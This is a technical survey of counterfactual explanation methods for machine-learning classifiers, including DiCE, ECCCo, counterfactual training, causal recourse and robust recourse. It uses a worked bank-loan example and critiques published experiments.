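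Suppose the bank's formula in the loan example ignores income and is 0.2 × years − 1.5. The applicant still scores −1.1 and still needs 5.5 more years. A search along the pattern of past customers will also raise her income by £16,500, since the decoder can't produce an extra year without an extra £3,000. The bank would then include income in its explanation even though its model doesn't use it. Freiesleben warns about this error in his example of gender.

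There are two good replies. First, the statement is still true, since the model does approve the altered applicant, and it may be a fair description of her in 5.5 years. Second, every counterfactual depends on more than the classifier. The MAD-weighted distance, which determines which of many valid counterfactuals she receives, also depends on how past customers vary.

The second reply shows that some outside influence is unavoidable, but a generative model can also force changes to features that the model being explained ignores. Under the MAD-weighted distance, the best answer never includes such changes, because every change increases the distance. With tabular data, the bank can check for them by restoring one feature at a time, as with race in the law-school data. If the applicant's income goes back to £30,000 and she is still approved, income was not part of the reason.

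How realistic a counterfactual should be depends on its purpose. An engineer looking for faults wants to know that faint noise can make the model classify a nine as a seven, and a method that produces only realistic digits would not reveal this. An applicant gains nothing from learning about a fault that no real application would trigger.

### Using what the classifier has learnt

Altmeyer and colleagues do without the second model. They distinguish plausibility from *faithfulness*, which is agreement with what the classifier has learnt about the desired class. Their method, ECCCo, aims for faithfulness first, so its counterfactuals should look realistic only to the extent that the classifier has learnt what real inputs look like.

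The method adds two terms to the usual loss. One is the *energy*, the target class's logit with its sign reversed. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so it stays the same when they all rise by the same amount, whereas the energy falls as the target logit rises. In some classifiers, this logit is high for typical members of the class and low for strange inputs, so lowering the energy moves x′ towards typical members.

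The other term uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a classifier's scores into a set of plausible labels. The user sets aside some labelled data and records the misfit between the classifier's output and each true label, for example 1 minus the probability it gave that label. A high quantile of these misfits becomes the cutoff, and labels with a misfit above it are excluded. Suppose the cutoff is 0.7. An altered applicant with a 55% probability of approval has a misfit of 0.45 for "approve" and 0.55 for "refuse", so both labels stay in the set. At 80%, the misfits are 0.2 and 0.8, so only "approve" remains. ECCCo penalises sets with more than one label, using a smoothed penalty that has a gradient. This pushes the counterfactual away from regions where the classifier is uncertain.

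The energy term can't help if the classifier has learnt nothing about what is typical. If the bank's linear score is treated as the target logit, every extra year in the job lowers the energy by 0.2 with no limit, so an applicant with two hundred years in the same job would have very low energy. For such a model the term favours extreme inputs, and the search needs limits on the features or a heavy weight on distance. ECCCo makes more sense for a flexible network, but even then the realism of its results depends on how the bank trained the network.

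To measure faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues generate sample inputs from the classifier. They start at random points and repeatedly step towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time. They then average the distance from the counterfactual to these samples. For plausibility, they average its distance to real examples in the desired class. This is easy to compute but favours the middle of the data even when no examples lie there. If the real examples form a ring, the average distance to them is about a fifth lower from the centre than from a point on the ring.

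### Better gradients for images

For large photographs, most recent methods use diffusion models or closely related models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. Earlier versions needed a generative model trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) instead uses ready-made generators, Stable Diffusion 3 for faces and PathLDM for tissue samples.

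Their search works on a compressed version of the photograph. At each generation step, the program estimates the finished picture in a single pass and decodes it. A classifier then supplies a gradient towards the desired label, while two penalties keep the compressed version close to the original. The program also restores regions that have barely changed, to keep the edits local.

Zeid and Bender take the gradient from a smoother copy of the classifier, trained to reproduce its probabilities. They argue that the original classifier's gradient is noisy and tends to lead to adversarial changes even when the search uses a realistic generator. The copy's training also includes blends of pairs of images, softened labels and adversarial examples, and its activation functions have fewer flat stretches.

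They tested this on a classifier that detects blond hair, changing only the source of the gradient. The middle column below gives the share of successful label changes on the original classifier that also changed a smoothed classifier's label. The last column gives the share of labels that changed on the smoothed classifier.

| Source of the gradient | Successes that carried over | Changed labels on the smoothed classifier |
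|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 44.4% | 28.0% |
| SmoothDiff | 52.2% | 35.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| Smoothed copy | 86.7% | 72.0% |

By this measure, more than half of the successes with the ordinary gradient were adversarial, even with the generator. But the test is partly circular, because the smoothed classifier used to judge the results was trained in much the same way as the copy that guides the search. The SmoothGrad result is more persuasive, because SmoothGrad averages the original classifier's gradient over noisy versions of the image and doesn't use the copy. The share of successes that weren't adversarial still rose from 44% to 80%. A bank or hospital worried about explaining the wrong classifier could use SmoothGrad and accept a smaller improvement.

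Zeid and Bender also tested whether the counterfactuals helped to repair faulty classifiers. In one test, all the cancerous tissue samples came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the hospital. Retraining with SCE-LITE-HQ's counterfactuals removed 47.9% of the classifier's errors, compared with 22.2% for the next best method, SCE, even though SCE had a higher share of non-adversarial changes (95.3% against 75.8%). In another test, where blond hair was correlated with being female, SCE-LITE-HQ and an older method called DIME removed almost the same proportion of errors (21.6% and 21.7%), although 100% of SCE-LITE-HQ's changes were non-adversarial and only 19.5% of DIME's were. These results suggest that changes that satisfy a smoothed classifier are not always the most useful for finding a fault.

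The objection about generative models applies to one of Zeid and Bender's examples, in which the search for a blond counterfactual on high-resolution faces also turned the eyes blue. They conclude that the classifier relies on eye colour, which an older method missed at low resolution. They may be right, but blue eyes and blond hair often go together in photographs, so the generator might have added the blue eyes by itself, just as the decoder added £16,500 to the applicant's income. Restoring the original eyes and running the classifier again would show whether eye colour affects its output.

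### Training the model to have better counterfactuals

If a realistic search can hide a classifier's faults, one alternative is to remove the faults, which is the aim of *Counterfactual Training*. In each round, the program takes some training examples, picks another class for each at random, and runs a gradient search towards that class. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss with four parts:

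- the ordinary classification error
- the energy of a real example from the target class, minus the energy of the counterfactual
- the classification error on points from early in the search
- a penalty that stops the energies from growing too large.

The second part lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of the counterfactuals the search found. If the search keeps producing applicants unlike any real customer, training makes later searches less likely to produce such applicants. Once the counterfactuals look like real examples, the two energies roughly cancel.

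The third part reuses the search's intermediate points. If no feature of a point has moved by more than a small amount, the program treats the point as an adversarial example and trains the model to give it the original label. This defines an adversarial example by the size of the change, whereas Freiesleben defines it by misclassification. It assumes that such a small change can't alter the true class, which is safe for most pictures but less so for an applicant who is already close to qualifying.

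The experiments cover four artificial datasets, four real tabular datasets and handwritten digits. They compare small neural networks trained in this way with the same networks trained in the ordinary way, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. Plausibility is again measured as the average distance to real examples in the target class, this time with absolute differences.

| Data | Reduction in average distance to real examples | Valid counterfactuals, ordinary training | Valid counterfactuals, new training |
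|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (artificial) | 59% | 51% | 100% |
| Income (Adult) | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 100% | 72% |
| Credit (Give Me Some Credit) | 11% | 100% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | 100% | 100% |

Over all nine datasets, the average reduction was 15.6%. A second measure, which compares the counterfactuals as a group with the real examples as a group, fell by 25.3% on average. That second average means little, because it includes a 70% increase on the digits with a standard error of 218 percentage points. Without the digits, the average reduction would be 37%. On the circles, the empty middle could have made the first measure overstate the improvement, but the second measure fell by 94%, so the improvement there looks real.

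The drop in validity is a bigger concern. On the credit card data, more than a quarter of searches failed on the new model, while none failed on the old one. The plausibility figures include only valid counterfactuals, so part of the 10% improvement might come from excluding difficult cases. The paper argues that training deliberately removes implausible solutions and that longer searches would succeed more often. The first point is reasonable, but an applicant whose search fails gets no explanation, and she might have preferred an imperfect one.

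Realistic counterfactuals can also be farther away, as in the applicant example. When the experimenters held some features fixed, such as age, valid counterfactuals were on average 18% closer with the new training. But they were 18% farther away on the credit card data and 35% farther on the digits. The paper attributes these increases mainly to the new training having removed the nearby adversarial solutions found in ordinary models.

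The clearest benefit is resistance to attack. When attacks changed each feature by up to 0.1, the accuracy of some ordinary networks fell almost to zero, while the new networks held up well. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where it fell substantially. Training with only the second or only the third part of the loss also helped, but the full loss gave the most consistent results.

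Comparing the search methods used during training gives some evidence for the objection to generative models. ECCCo worked best, while REVISE often gave smaller improvements and was more likely to make the counterfactuals less plausible. The paper explains that a classifier can't learn much from counterfactuals that depend largely on a separate autoencoder. If REVISE's realistic outputs had mainly reflected what the classifier itself had learned about the data, training on them should have helped more.

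Counterfactual training takes longer than ordinary training, though using it only for the second half of training also worked. It applies only to classification, so it wouldn't help with the law students' predicted grades. It also can't explain a decision an existing model has already made. A bank that retrains its model can offer future applicants more plausible explanations, but a woman refused last month is entitled to ask about the model that refused her.

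## Several counterfactuals at once and limits on what may change

The loan applicant's closest counterfactual is another 5.5 years in her job. This may be true and realistic, but it doesn't help her if she needs the money this year. Wachter and colleagues conceded in 2017 that the smallest change "may not always be the most helpful", and they recommended giving people several different counterfactuals.

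Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a more general reason. A method that returns one counterfactual has to balance closeness against realism, the number of changes and other criteria. The right balance depends on what the recipient needs, which the bank usually doesn't know. Laugel and colleagues also find that designers rarely defend the balance they pick. Given several counterfactuals, the applicant can choose for herself, provided they differ in ways that matter to her.

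### Why random restarts are not enough

Wachter and colleagues suggested running the search from several random starting points and keeping the different minima. Russell points out that this can't work for a linear score, because the loss then has only one minimum. With the bank's two-feature formula, every starting point would give the same answer, "5.5 more years".

With a neural network, how varied the counterfactuals from random starts are depends on the data. Sanderson and colleagues searched for sets of counterfactuals from random starts, using only a prediction loss and a distance, and scored each set's variety from 0 to 1. The average was 0.86 on credit approval data and 0.82 on fetal health data, but only 0.04 on obesity data, where the counterfactuals must have been nearly identical. Adding a reward for variety raised the obesity score to 0.84.

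Russell forbids changes that earlier explanations have used. The applicant first hears about the 5.5 years. The program then fixes her years in the job and solves again, which gives £22,000 more income. Fixing her income too would leave no solution, so the program drops that restriction, gets the £22,000 answer again and stops. The rule is clear, and the applicant learns something from the list ending. But she never hears that £10,000 more income and three more years together would also be enough, though that combination might suit her best. The method also relies on integer programming, which Russell applied only to linear classifiers.

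### DiCE: one loss for the whole set

DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, searches for k counterfactuals together, for any differentiable model. With λ on the prediction loss, it solves

minimise over x′₁, …, x′ₖ: (λ/k) Σᵢ ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), y′) + (1/k) Σᵢ d(x, x′ᵢ) − μ·det(K),

where ℓ is the hinge loss and μ is the weight on variety. (The original formula has a weight of 0.5 on the distance and 1 on variety, which is the same as λ = 2 and μ = 2.) K is a table with k rows and k columns, whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is

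Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ)).

An entry is 1 if the two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. For two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, the determinant of this table is

det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + d)².

The reward is 0 at a distance of 0, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.99 at a distance of 9. The first unit of distance adds 0.75 and the next eight add only 0.24 in total, so the reward pushes duplicates apart but does little to push the search towards extreme inputs.

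With three or more counterfactuals, one duplicate reduces the reward to zero, because a table with two identical rows has a determinant of zero. Suppose two of three counterfactuals are identical and the third is 9 away from both. Their average separation is 6, but the determinant is 0. Three counterfactuals that are each 1 away from the others have an average separation of only 1, but a determinant of 0.5.

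DiCE measures continuous and categorical features separately. For continuous features, the distance is the average change in MADs. For categorical features, it is the share of features whose category differs. Both features in the bank's example are continuous, so adding 5.5 years gives a distance of 0.92 and adding £22,000 gives 1.38. Among pairs that exactly reach the threshold, the loss is lowest when one counterfactual adds 5.5 years and the other adds £22,000. Halving μ changes the second counterfactual, which then adds about £16,500 and 1.4 years.

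The determinant depends on how far apart the counterfactuals are, not on whether they give different advice. "£22,000 more" and "£60,000 more" both change the same feature, yet their determinant is 0.912, slightly higher than the 0.908 for "5.5 more years" and "£22,000 more". The loss penalises "£60,000 more" for its distance from the applicant's own data, but it doesn't require two counterfactuals to change different features. Laugel and colleagues find that researchers have proposed many definitions of diversity, some of which conflict.

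The search starts all k counterfactuals at random points. Candidates that started at the same point would have the same gradient and never separate. Adam then runs for up to 5,000 steps, or until the loss has settled and the counterfactuals are valid. Afterwards the program undoes small changes in continuous features, as long as the counterfactual stays valid. A change is small if it is below both the feature's MAD and the tenth percentile of the non-zero distances from the median. For the seven customers in the earlier MAD example, that means income changes of less than £4,000.

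Mothilal and colleagues use the same λ and μ for everyone because they think it would be problematic to give people explanations produced with different settings. Wachter and colleagues raise λ separately for each person, but they apply the same rule to everyone, and it is the one that pushes each counterfactual towards the target, so fixed weights don't seem clearly fairer.

### What the tests found

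Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, LendingClub loans, German credit and reoffending (COMPAS), with 500 people from each dataset. They counted a counterfactual as valid only if it changed the prediction and differed from the others in its set. For neural networks, nearly 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on all four datasets, for every set size up to ten. With random restarts, the share fell as the sets got larger. On the reoffending data, most of the ten counterfactuals from restarts were duplicates or failures, and none of the simpler methods found more than six valid ones for anyone.

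On the LendingClub data, DiCE's sets of ten were up to eleven times as varied in their continuous features as those of the simpler methods, but its counterfactuals were farther from the original data. With logistic regression, DiCE also found more counterfactuals than Russell's method, which never returned more than four on the reoffending data. This is partly because Russell's rule is designed to stop when there are no new changes left to try.

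A varied list of counterfactuals can still be useless if the person can't make the changes. Mothilal and colleagues print four counterfactuals for a LendingClub applicant, which differ in income, home ownership, state of residence and the purpose of the loan. But all four also require a better loan grade, which LendingClub assigns. One requires the applicant's credit history to be 23 years long instead of 26, and another requires it to be 40.

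They also tried to measure how much a reader could learn from a set of counterfactuals. In place of a reader, they used a nearest-neighbour rule based only on the original input and its counterfactuals. For any new input, it predicts the outcome of whichever of these is closest. They compared its predictions with the model's on 1,000 random inputs near the original. On the income data, with four counterfactuals and inputs within half a MAD of the original, the rule had an F1 score of 0.44, compared with 0.19 for LIME, which used 5,000 samples. (F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are right with the share of real positives found, and 1 is perfect.) LIME did better in one setting on the LendingClub data.

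This is weak evidence for diversity. Counterfactuals from random restarts scored about as well as DiCE's on three of the four datasets, and most of the improvement came with the first two counterfactuals. The rule is also a poor model of a reader. If the applicant has two years in her job and learns that 7.5 would have been enough, the rule predicts approval from 4.75 years up, because that is halfway between the two. Anyone who understood that 7.5 was the minimum would predict better. By this test, a counterfactual at 13 years would be more informative, because the halfway point would then be the real threshold. Mothilal and colleagues present the test as a proxy and leave experiments with people to future work.

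DiCE's success rate is lower on larger problems. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) applied DiCE to a neural network that uses 222 features to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. They kept DiCE's weights at their defaults and varied only the number of counterfactuals requested.

| Counterfactuals requested per patient | Valid and distinct, on average | Patients with a complete set, out of 200 |
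|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 198 |
| 2 | 92% | 187 |
| 4 | 86% | 134 |
| 6 | 72% | 65 |
| 8 | 68% | 53 |

On the income, LendingClub and German credit data, the average never fell below 96%. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues conclude that diverse counterfactuals are harder to find for the hospital data. One possible reason is that 200 of the features record whether a patient has a particular complaint, and rounding a value such as 0.4 back to "no" can undo a change. But requests for eight counterfactuals still produced more than five usable ones on average, which is probably as many as most people want to read. Mothilal and colleagues worry that a long list could make choosing harder.

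### What later methods add

GradCFA, the 2025 method of Sanderson and colleagues, keeps DiCE's determinant and adds two terms to the loss: the share of features that have changed by more than a set amount, and the average distance from each counterfactual to the nearest real examples. The second term favours realistic results. The first has no useful gradient, so it can't guide the direction of the search. It can still affect the result, because the total loss determines when the program adds noise and tries again, and which attempt it keeps.

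The table gives the results on the credit approval data. CARE is a method that uses a genetic algorithm.

| Method | Variety (higher is better) | Distance to real examples (lower is better) | Share of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.56 | 10% |
| DiCE | 0.84 | 0.51 | 28% |
| CARE | 0.68 | 0.47 | 56% |
| GradCFA | 0.96 | 0.37 | 18% |

GradCFA scores well in the table, but its loss includes the same quantities that the table reports, and Sanderson and colleagues tuned it on the test data. The comparison with DiCE is still informative, because both methods reward variety in the same way and GradCFA changed fewer features.

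*DiCE-Extended* (Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz, 2025) adds a term meant to make counterfactuals robust to small disturbances. The program adds slight noise to a counterfactual, converts both versions to lists of zeros and ones, and computes their overlap as twice the number of ones they share divided by the total number of ones in both lists. The term can't do this job because the formula never runs the model on the noisy version, so it doesn't measure whether the decision would hold. Converting the values to zeros and ones also removes the gradient. In the paper's trials, the computed robustness varied by only about 0.0003 over the whole range of weights tested.

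They nevertheless report higher validity than DiCE in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and software, for example 90% instead of 49% on the reoffending data with one of the neural networks. In the other two combinations, both on German credit, validity was lower (45% instead of 70%, and 48% instead of 49%). The new term is unlikely to have caused differences this large. Their figures for ordinary DiCE, from 18% to 89%, are also far below the nearly 100% that Mothilal and colleagues found on the same four datasets, so something else in the set-up probably affects validity more than the new term does.

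In *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026) change the distance instead. They start from the words the recipient would use for each feature. Suppose the applicant calls up to two years in a job "new", four to eight years "settled" and twelve or more "long-serving". Their method, DiCE_f, gives "new" the value 0, "settled" 0.5 and "long-serving" 1, and the value rises steadily between these ranges. Going from five years to seven then counts as no change, because she would call both "settled".

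They tested this on a model that predicts flight delays. With ordinary DiCE, only 30.8% of counterfactuals consisted entirely of changes that the recipient's words could express. With DiCE_f, all of them did, which the design guarantees. Median variety rose from 2.83 to 7.58, but they measured it on the scale that DiCE_f searches. The new scale was designed for gradient search, but the model was a set of boosted trees, whose gradient is zero, so the experiment doesn't show how well the scale works for that purpose. Tests with users are still under way.

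The loan applicant needs 7.5 years, which falls inside "settled", so she can't tell from the word alone whether she would qualify. The bank could avoid this by training its model on the same scale. On the flight data, doing so reduced accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but the bank would then need different models for applicants with different vocabularies.

### How limits enter the search

None of these terms prevents the search from producing impossible changes. In GradCFA's example from the obesity data, all five counterfactuals make the person 3 to 10 centimetres shorter. In its credit example, two of the five make the applicant younger. The program has settings that would have ruled out these changes.

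There are four common kinds of limit:

- *Frozen features*. After each step, the program restores the original value, so the feature never changes.
- *Ranges*. The program clips each feature to its allowed range, as in the basic search.
- *One-way changes*. The range begins or ends at the person's present value. Age, for example, can go up but not down.
- *Personal cost weights*. The program multiplies each feature's term in the distance by a number that represents how hard that feature is for this person to change.

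Suppose the applicant wants the loan within a year, so she can add at most one year in the job. The search adds that year, which raises her score by 0.2, and makes up the other 0.9 with £18,000 more income. If she can't add any time in the job, she needs £22,000 more income. A weight that penalises changes to years in the job is less strict than a limit. The closest counterfactual switches from years in the job to income only when that weight exceeds 1.5.

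It is better to apply limits during the search than to filter the results afterwards, because filtering can leave a person with no counterfactuals, while a search that respects the limits can look for others that meet them. When Mothilal and colleagues filtered counterfactuals for the income data, they had to discard more than a third of those that changed someone's education. Most of the discarded ones gave the person a higher degree without making them any older. For people who already had advanced degrees, up to half of the counterfactuals took a degree away.

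When some features can't change, there may be no counterfactual to find. Sanderson and colleagues froze one feature at a time in the credit approval data. When they froze the record of past defaults, the average predicted probability of approval reached only 0.37, and the search failed within its allotted steps. This suggests that many of these applicants were refused because of something in their past that they couldn't change, though it doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists.

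### Who should set the limits

The applicant knows best what she can change, but she may find it hard to say whether a year in the job is 1.2 or 1.8 times as difficult as a given rise in income. Mothilal and colleagues suggest the easier method of showing her a first set of counterfactuals, letting her rule out changes she can't make, and searching again. The bank can reasonably set the limits that apply to everyone, such as that age can't decrease.

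However, the bank also has an interest in what the explanation leaves out. If the bank holds race or age fixed, no explanation will include them, even when they decided the outcome. In an example from Mothilal and colleagues, a defendant would have received bail had he been Caucasian. They accept that he can't act on this counterfactual, but they keep it because it gives an accurate picture of the model. Another counterfactual in the same set, with nine earlier offences instead of ten and a lesser charge, would have looked like an ordinary explanation on its own.

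Freezing features such as age makes sense for advice, because an applicant who asks how to get a loan doesn't want to hear that she should have been younger. But an explanation is also supposed to give her grounds to contest the decision. The bank can provide both by running the search twice, once with every feature free and once with her limits, and labeling the results accordingly. The extra search would take very little computing time.

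Comparing the two results also shows how much the frozen features matter. In the law-school data, Person 3, who is Black, would need an LSAT score of 33.5 if race could also change, but about 51 if race were frozen, which is above the test's maximum. If the law school gave only the second answer, the student would conclude that their LSAT score was far too low. Both answers would show that race accounted for most of the shortfall.

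## What a person can conclude from the result

Suppose the bank tells the loan applicant that it would have lent to her if she had been in her job for seven and a half years instead of two. She might take this as a fact about the bank's model, as grounds for contesting the refusal, or as advice to stay in her job for another five and a half years. The search establishes only the fact about the model. Whether she also has grounds to contest the refusal, or good advice, depends on information that the search doesn't use.

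The counterfactual is easy to verify, but it applies only to the model that made the decision. As Wachter and colleagues point out, the bank therefore has to compute it when it makes the decision or keep a copy of that model. A feature that the explanation leaves out may still have affected the decision, as with race in the law-school data.

### Grounds for contesting the decision

The search treats the features as independent of one another. When it tries 7.5 years in the job, it leaves her income at £30,000, although few people go that long without a raise. Wachter and colleagues admit that this assumption is naive, but they argue that it suits a person checking her records for errors, because a mistyped start date doesn't change her recorded income. They add that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain. For the diabetes data, someone would have to work out how age, body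 mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another, and then explain this to the patients.

A counterfactual explanation can help an applicant find an error in her data, but it can also point her away from one. Suppose the bank has correctly recorded her two years in the job but has her income as £30,000 when she earns £52,000. Correcting her income would get her the loan, yet the explanation mentions only her years in the job. The nearest counterfactual is the most likely error only if the spread of the bank's errors in each feature is proportional to how much its customers vary in that feature. A bank that takes start dates from payroll records and lets applicants type in their own incomes will probably have most of its errors in income. To check her data properly, she needs several counterfactuals or a list of everything the model used.

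How much a good objection helps the applicant depends on how the bank handles it. Wachter and colleagues distinguish four procedures that the GDPR might allow. An employee could make a new decision without the model, make one using both the model's output and her objections, or check the inputs and let the model decide again. The bank could also rerun the model without involving an employee. If the employee ignores the model, knowing why it refused her has no practical effect on the new decision. In the other cases, that knowledge can help her find a wrong input or a doubtful inference.

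### Advice and the effects of acting on it

The independence assumption does more harm when the applicant wants advice. Suppose her employer gives her a £3,000 raise for every year she stays. Each year then adds 0.2 to her score directly and 0.15 through her income, so she closes the gap of 1.1 in just over three years rather than the five and a half the bank told her.

The counterfactual can also understate the change she needs. She might choose the one with £22,000 more income and change employers to earn it. Her time in the job then drops to zero, her score at £52,000 is −0.4, and the bank refuses her again, because with no time in the job she would have needed £60,000.

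*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) bases a general objection on such side effects. In its example, a bank lends if salary plus five times the applicant's bank balance reaches $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. If the two features are independent, he needs a raise of $25,000, or 33%. But if people save 30% of their salary, every extra dollar of salary also adds 30 cents to the balance, so it raises the total by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars. A raise of $10,000, or about 13%, is then enough.

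Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of altered inputs:

minimise over A: cost(A) subject to f(x_A) = y′,

where A is a set of actions and x_A is the person's data after the effects of those actions have spread. To find x_A, the program first works out the part of the balance that the salary doesn't explain, which is $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500. It then sets the salary to $85,000 and recomputes the balance as 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000. If the equations that link the features are differentiable, a gradient search can backpropagate through them to the actions.

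This also corrects the mistake of freezing features that can change indirectly. A bank might hold an applicant's credit score fixed because she can't change it directly, but the score may rise when she earns or saves more. Karimi and colleagues let it change as a result of other actions but forbid the program to change it directly. Features that can't change, such as race, stay fixed.

Karimi and colleagues tested the approach on German credit data with 50 people whom a model had classed as risky. Acting on the ordinary counterfactual took an average of 39% more effort than the best action when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The ordinary method recommended that one 32-year-old man wait six years, while the causal method recommended that he wait one year and borrow $800 less. The direction of these results was certain in advance, because the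 causal method minimises the same measure of effort used to compare the two methods. Only the size of the difference is informative, and it depends on causal equations that they estimated by linear regression.

If those equations are wrong, the causal advice can fail where the ordinary counterfactual would have worked. Suppose the man with the $75,000 salary gets his $10,000 raise but saves only 10% of it. His total comes to $215,000, and the bank refuses him. With the $100,000 salary in the ordinary counterfactual, he would have qualified without saving any of the raise. Ignoring side effects is therefore cautious when they help the applicant, but it can lead to a refusal when they hurt him.

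Karimi and colleagues are right about advice, and the defence based on data errors doesn't answer their objection. But a bank rarely knows the causal relations in an applicant's life, while the applicant may know some of them quite well. Wachter and colleagues mention a proposal by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale to let consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effect. The applicant could enter the salary and start date of a job she has been offered, and neither she nor the bank would need a causal model.

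Further assumptions remain. Barocas and colleagues list several that people easily overlook when they use such explanations:

- The change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
- The features matter only for this decision.
- The model is monotonic, which means that going further in the recommended direction never hurts.
- The outcome is a simple yes or no.

The bank's formula is monotonic, but a neural network may not be, so an applicant who is told she needs 7.5 years and returns with nine could, in principle, still be refused. A bank may also approve her at a high interest rate, which a counterfactual about approval doesn't show. And if she stays in a job she dislikes to get the loan, the distance measures the added years but not what she gives up elsewhere.

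### After the bank retrains the model

Barocas and colleagues also include a stable model among their assumptions. After five and a half years, the bank will almost certainly have retrained its model on newer customers. A counterfactual exactly on the decision boundary fails if retraining lowers its score at all. If retraining is equally likely to raise or lower that score, half of all retrained models will refuse an applicant who did exactly what the bank recommended.

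The table gives the failure rate for larger changes, assuming retraining shifts her score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Years added | Score under the present model | Distance in MADs | Retrained models that refuse her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0 | 1.83 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 31% |
| 6.5 | 0.2 | 2.17 | 16% |
| 7.5 | 0.4 | 2.50 | 2% |

Two more years in the job therefore remove nearly all the risk. This partly justifies the hinge loss's margin, although the margin's size is unrelated to how much the model is likely to change.

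Researchers call a counterfactual *robust* if it survives such changes. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give the usual definition:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to P[M′(x′) = approve] ≥ p,

where M′ is a model drawn at random from those the bank might use next, and p is the required chance of approval. In the example above, a p of 0.95 requires about 7.1 more years. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes work by Forel and colleagues that applies the same idea to random forests, where retraining gives different trees partly by chance.

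A stricter approach protects against the worst model within some range. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, solve

minimise over x′, maximise over θ′: ℓ(f_θ′(x′), 1) + κ·d(x, x′),

where θ′ is a list of model weights that differs from the present one by at most a total amount α, and κ is the weight on distance. For logistic regression, the worst change puts the whole of α into a single weight, the one attached to the feature with the largest value. The program therefore solves one simpler problem for each weight and each direction of change, and keeps the best answer. Kyaw and colleagues claim that this also works when one measures the total change by its Euclidean length, but their argument holds only for the sum of absolute changes. The worst change of a given Euclidean length spreads over all the weights.

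Suppose the bank's two weights could fall by 10% in total. In the worst case for the applicant, the weight on years falls by the full 10%, and she needs 6.3 more years instead of 5.5, an increase of 15%. If both weights could fall by 10% at once, she would need 7.2 more years, an increase of 30%.

Kyaw and colleagues report the sum of the worst-case prediction loss and the weighted distance, which they call the "price". On German credit data with logistic regression and κ = 0.1, their method's average sum was 0.68 for a small allowed change in the model (α = 0.1) and 0.85 for a larger one (α = 0.5). For ROAR, an earlier gradient method, it was 0.83 and 1.03. On data about small-business loans, the sum rose from 0.27 to 0.32 with the new method and from 0.44 to 1.25 with ROAR. The new method is clearly better by this measure, but the sum doesn't show how much farther the applicants had to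 go. For a neural network, the new method uses a linear approximation around the applicant's data, so it no longer guarantees the best answer.

Leofante and colleagues report validity and cost separately, but they tested missing input values, not retraining. With one value missing, robust methods had a median validity of 0.856, significantly higher than that of the other methods. The robust methods all proposed costlier changes than a method that only minimised cost, and among them, higher validity went with higher cost.

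Ganesh and colleagues object that robust methods put the whole burden of robustness on the applicant. They also find that when a method limits how much a model's weights can change, the permitted changes usually include ones that produce bad models no bank would deploy. The applicant therefore protects herself against models that she will never face. For their tests, they split each of 39 datasets into an earlier and a later period, trained 100 models on the later data and kept those that were about equally accurate.

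Stronger robustness provably pushes counterfactuals towards regions where approvals clearly outnumber refusals in the data, and these regions tend to reflect what the majority does. Someone with a high income and many short jobs might qualify today, but if few past customers were like her, retrained models may give her different decisions. A robust search may then recommend that she stay in one job, as most customers do. In experiments, robustness widened existing disparities between groups.

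Ganesh and colleagues propose that the bank train several equally good models and deploy one that accepts more of the counterfactuals the bank has already given applicants. If 70% of the candidate models would accept a given counterfactual, a model chosen at random will reject it 30% of the time, but three independent candidates will all reject it only 2.7% of the time. The gain will be smaller in practice because a bank has thousands of applicants and one model may not suit them all. The contract that Wachter and colleagues suggested would protect an applicant better, since the bank would have to honour its statement whichever model it used. But the bank would also have to lend to some people whom its newer model rates as bad risks, so banks will probably prefer contracts that expire soon.

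### What people learn from counterfactuals

A person can understand little from a counterfactual even when it is true and the model is stable. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether people learn more from the nearest counterfactual or from a plausible one. Participants played zookeepers looking for a good diet for a group of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determined how much the alien group grew or shrank. After every second round, they saw choices that would have given a better result. Some participants saw the nearest such choices, while others saw only choices that occurred in the tree's training data.

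Kuhl and colleagues expected plausible counterfactuals to work better than the nearest ones. They recruited 100 people online and analysed 74 after excluding those who rushed or paid too little attention. The group with the nearest counterfactuals improved faster and had significantly more aliens in the last two rounds, with standardised differences of 0.69 and 1.10. The published t-values for these rounds appear to be swapped. After a correction for twelve comparisons, only the difference in the final round would remain significant, but it is large and in the opposite direction to the prediction.

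The better players didn't understand the rules better. When asked which of the five plants were relevant, the nearest group classified an average of 2.9 correctly and the plausible group 3.2, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. The difference between the groups wasn't significant, and only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing. So people can use counterfactuals to get better results without being able to say what the model depends on.

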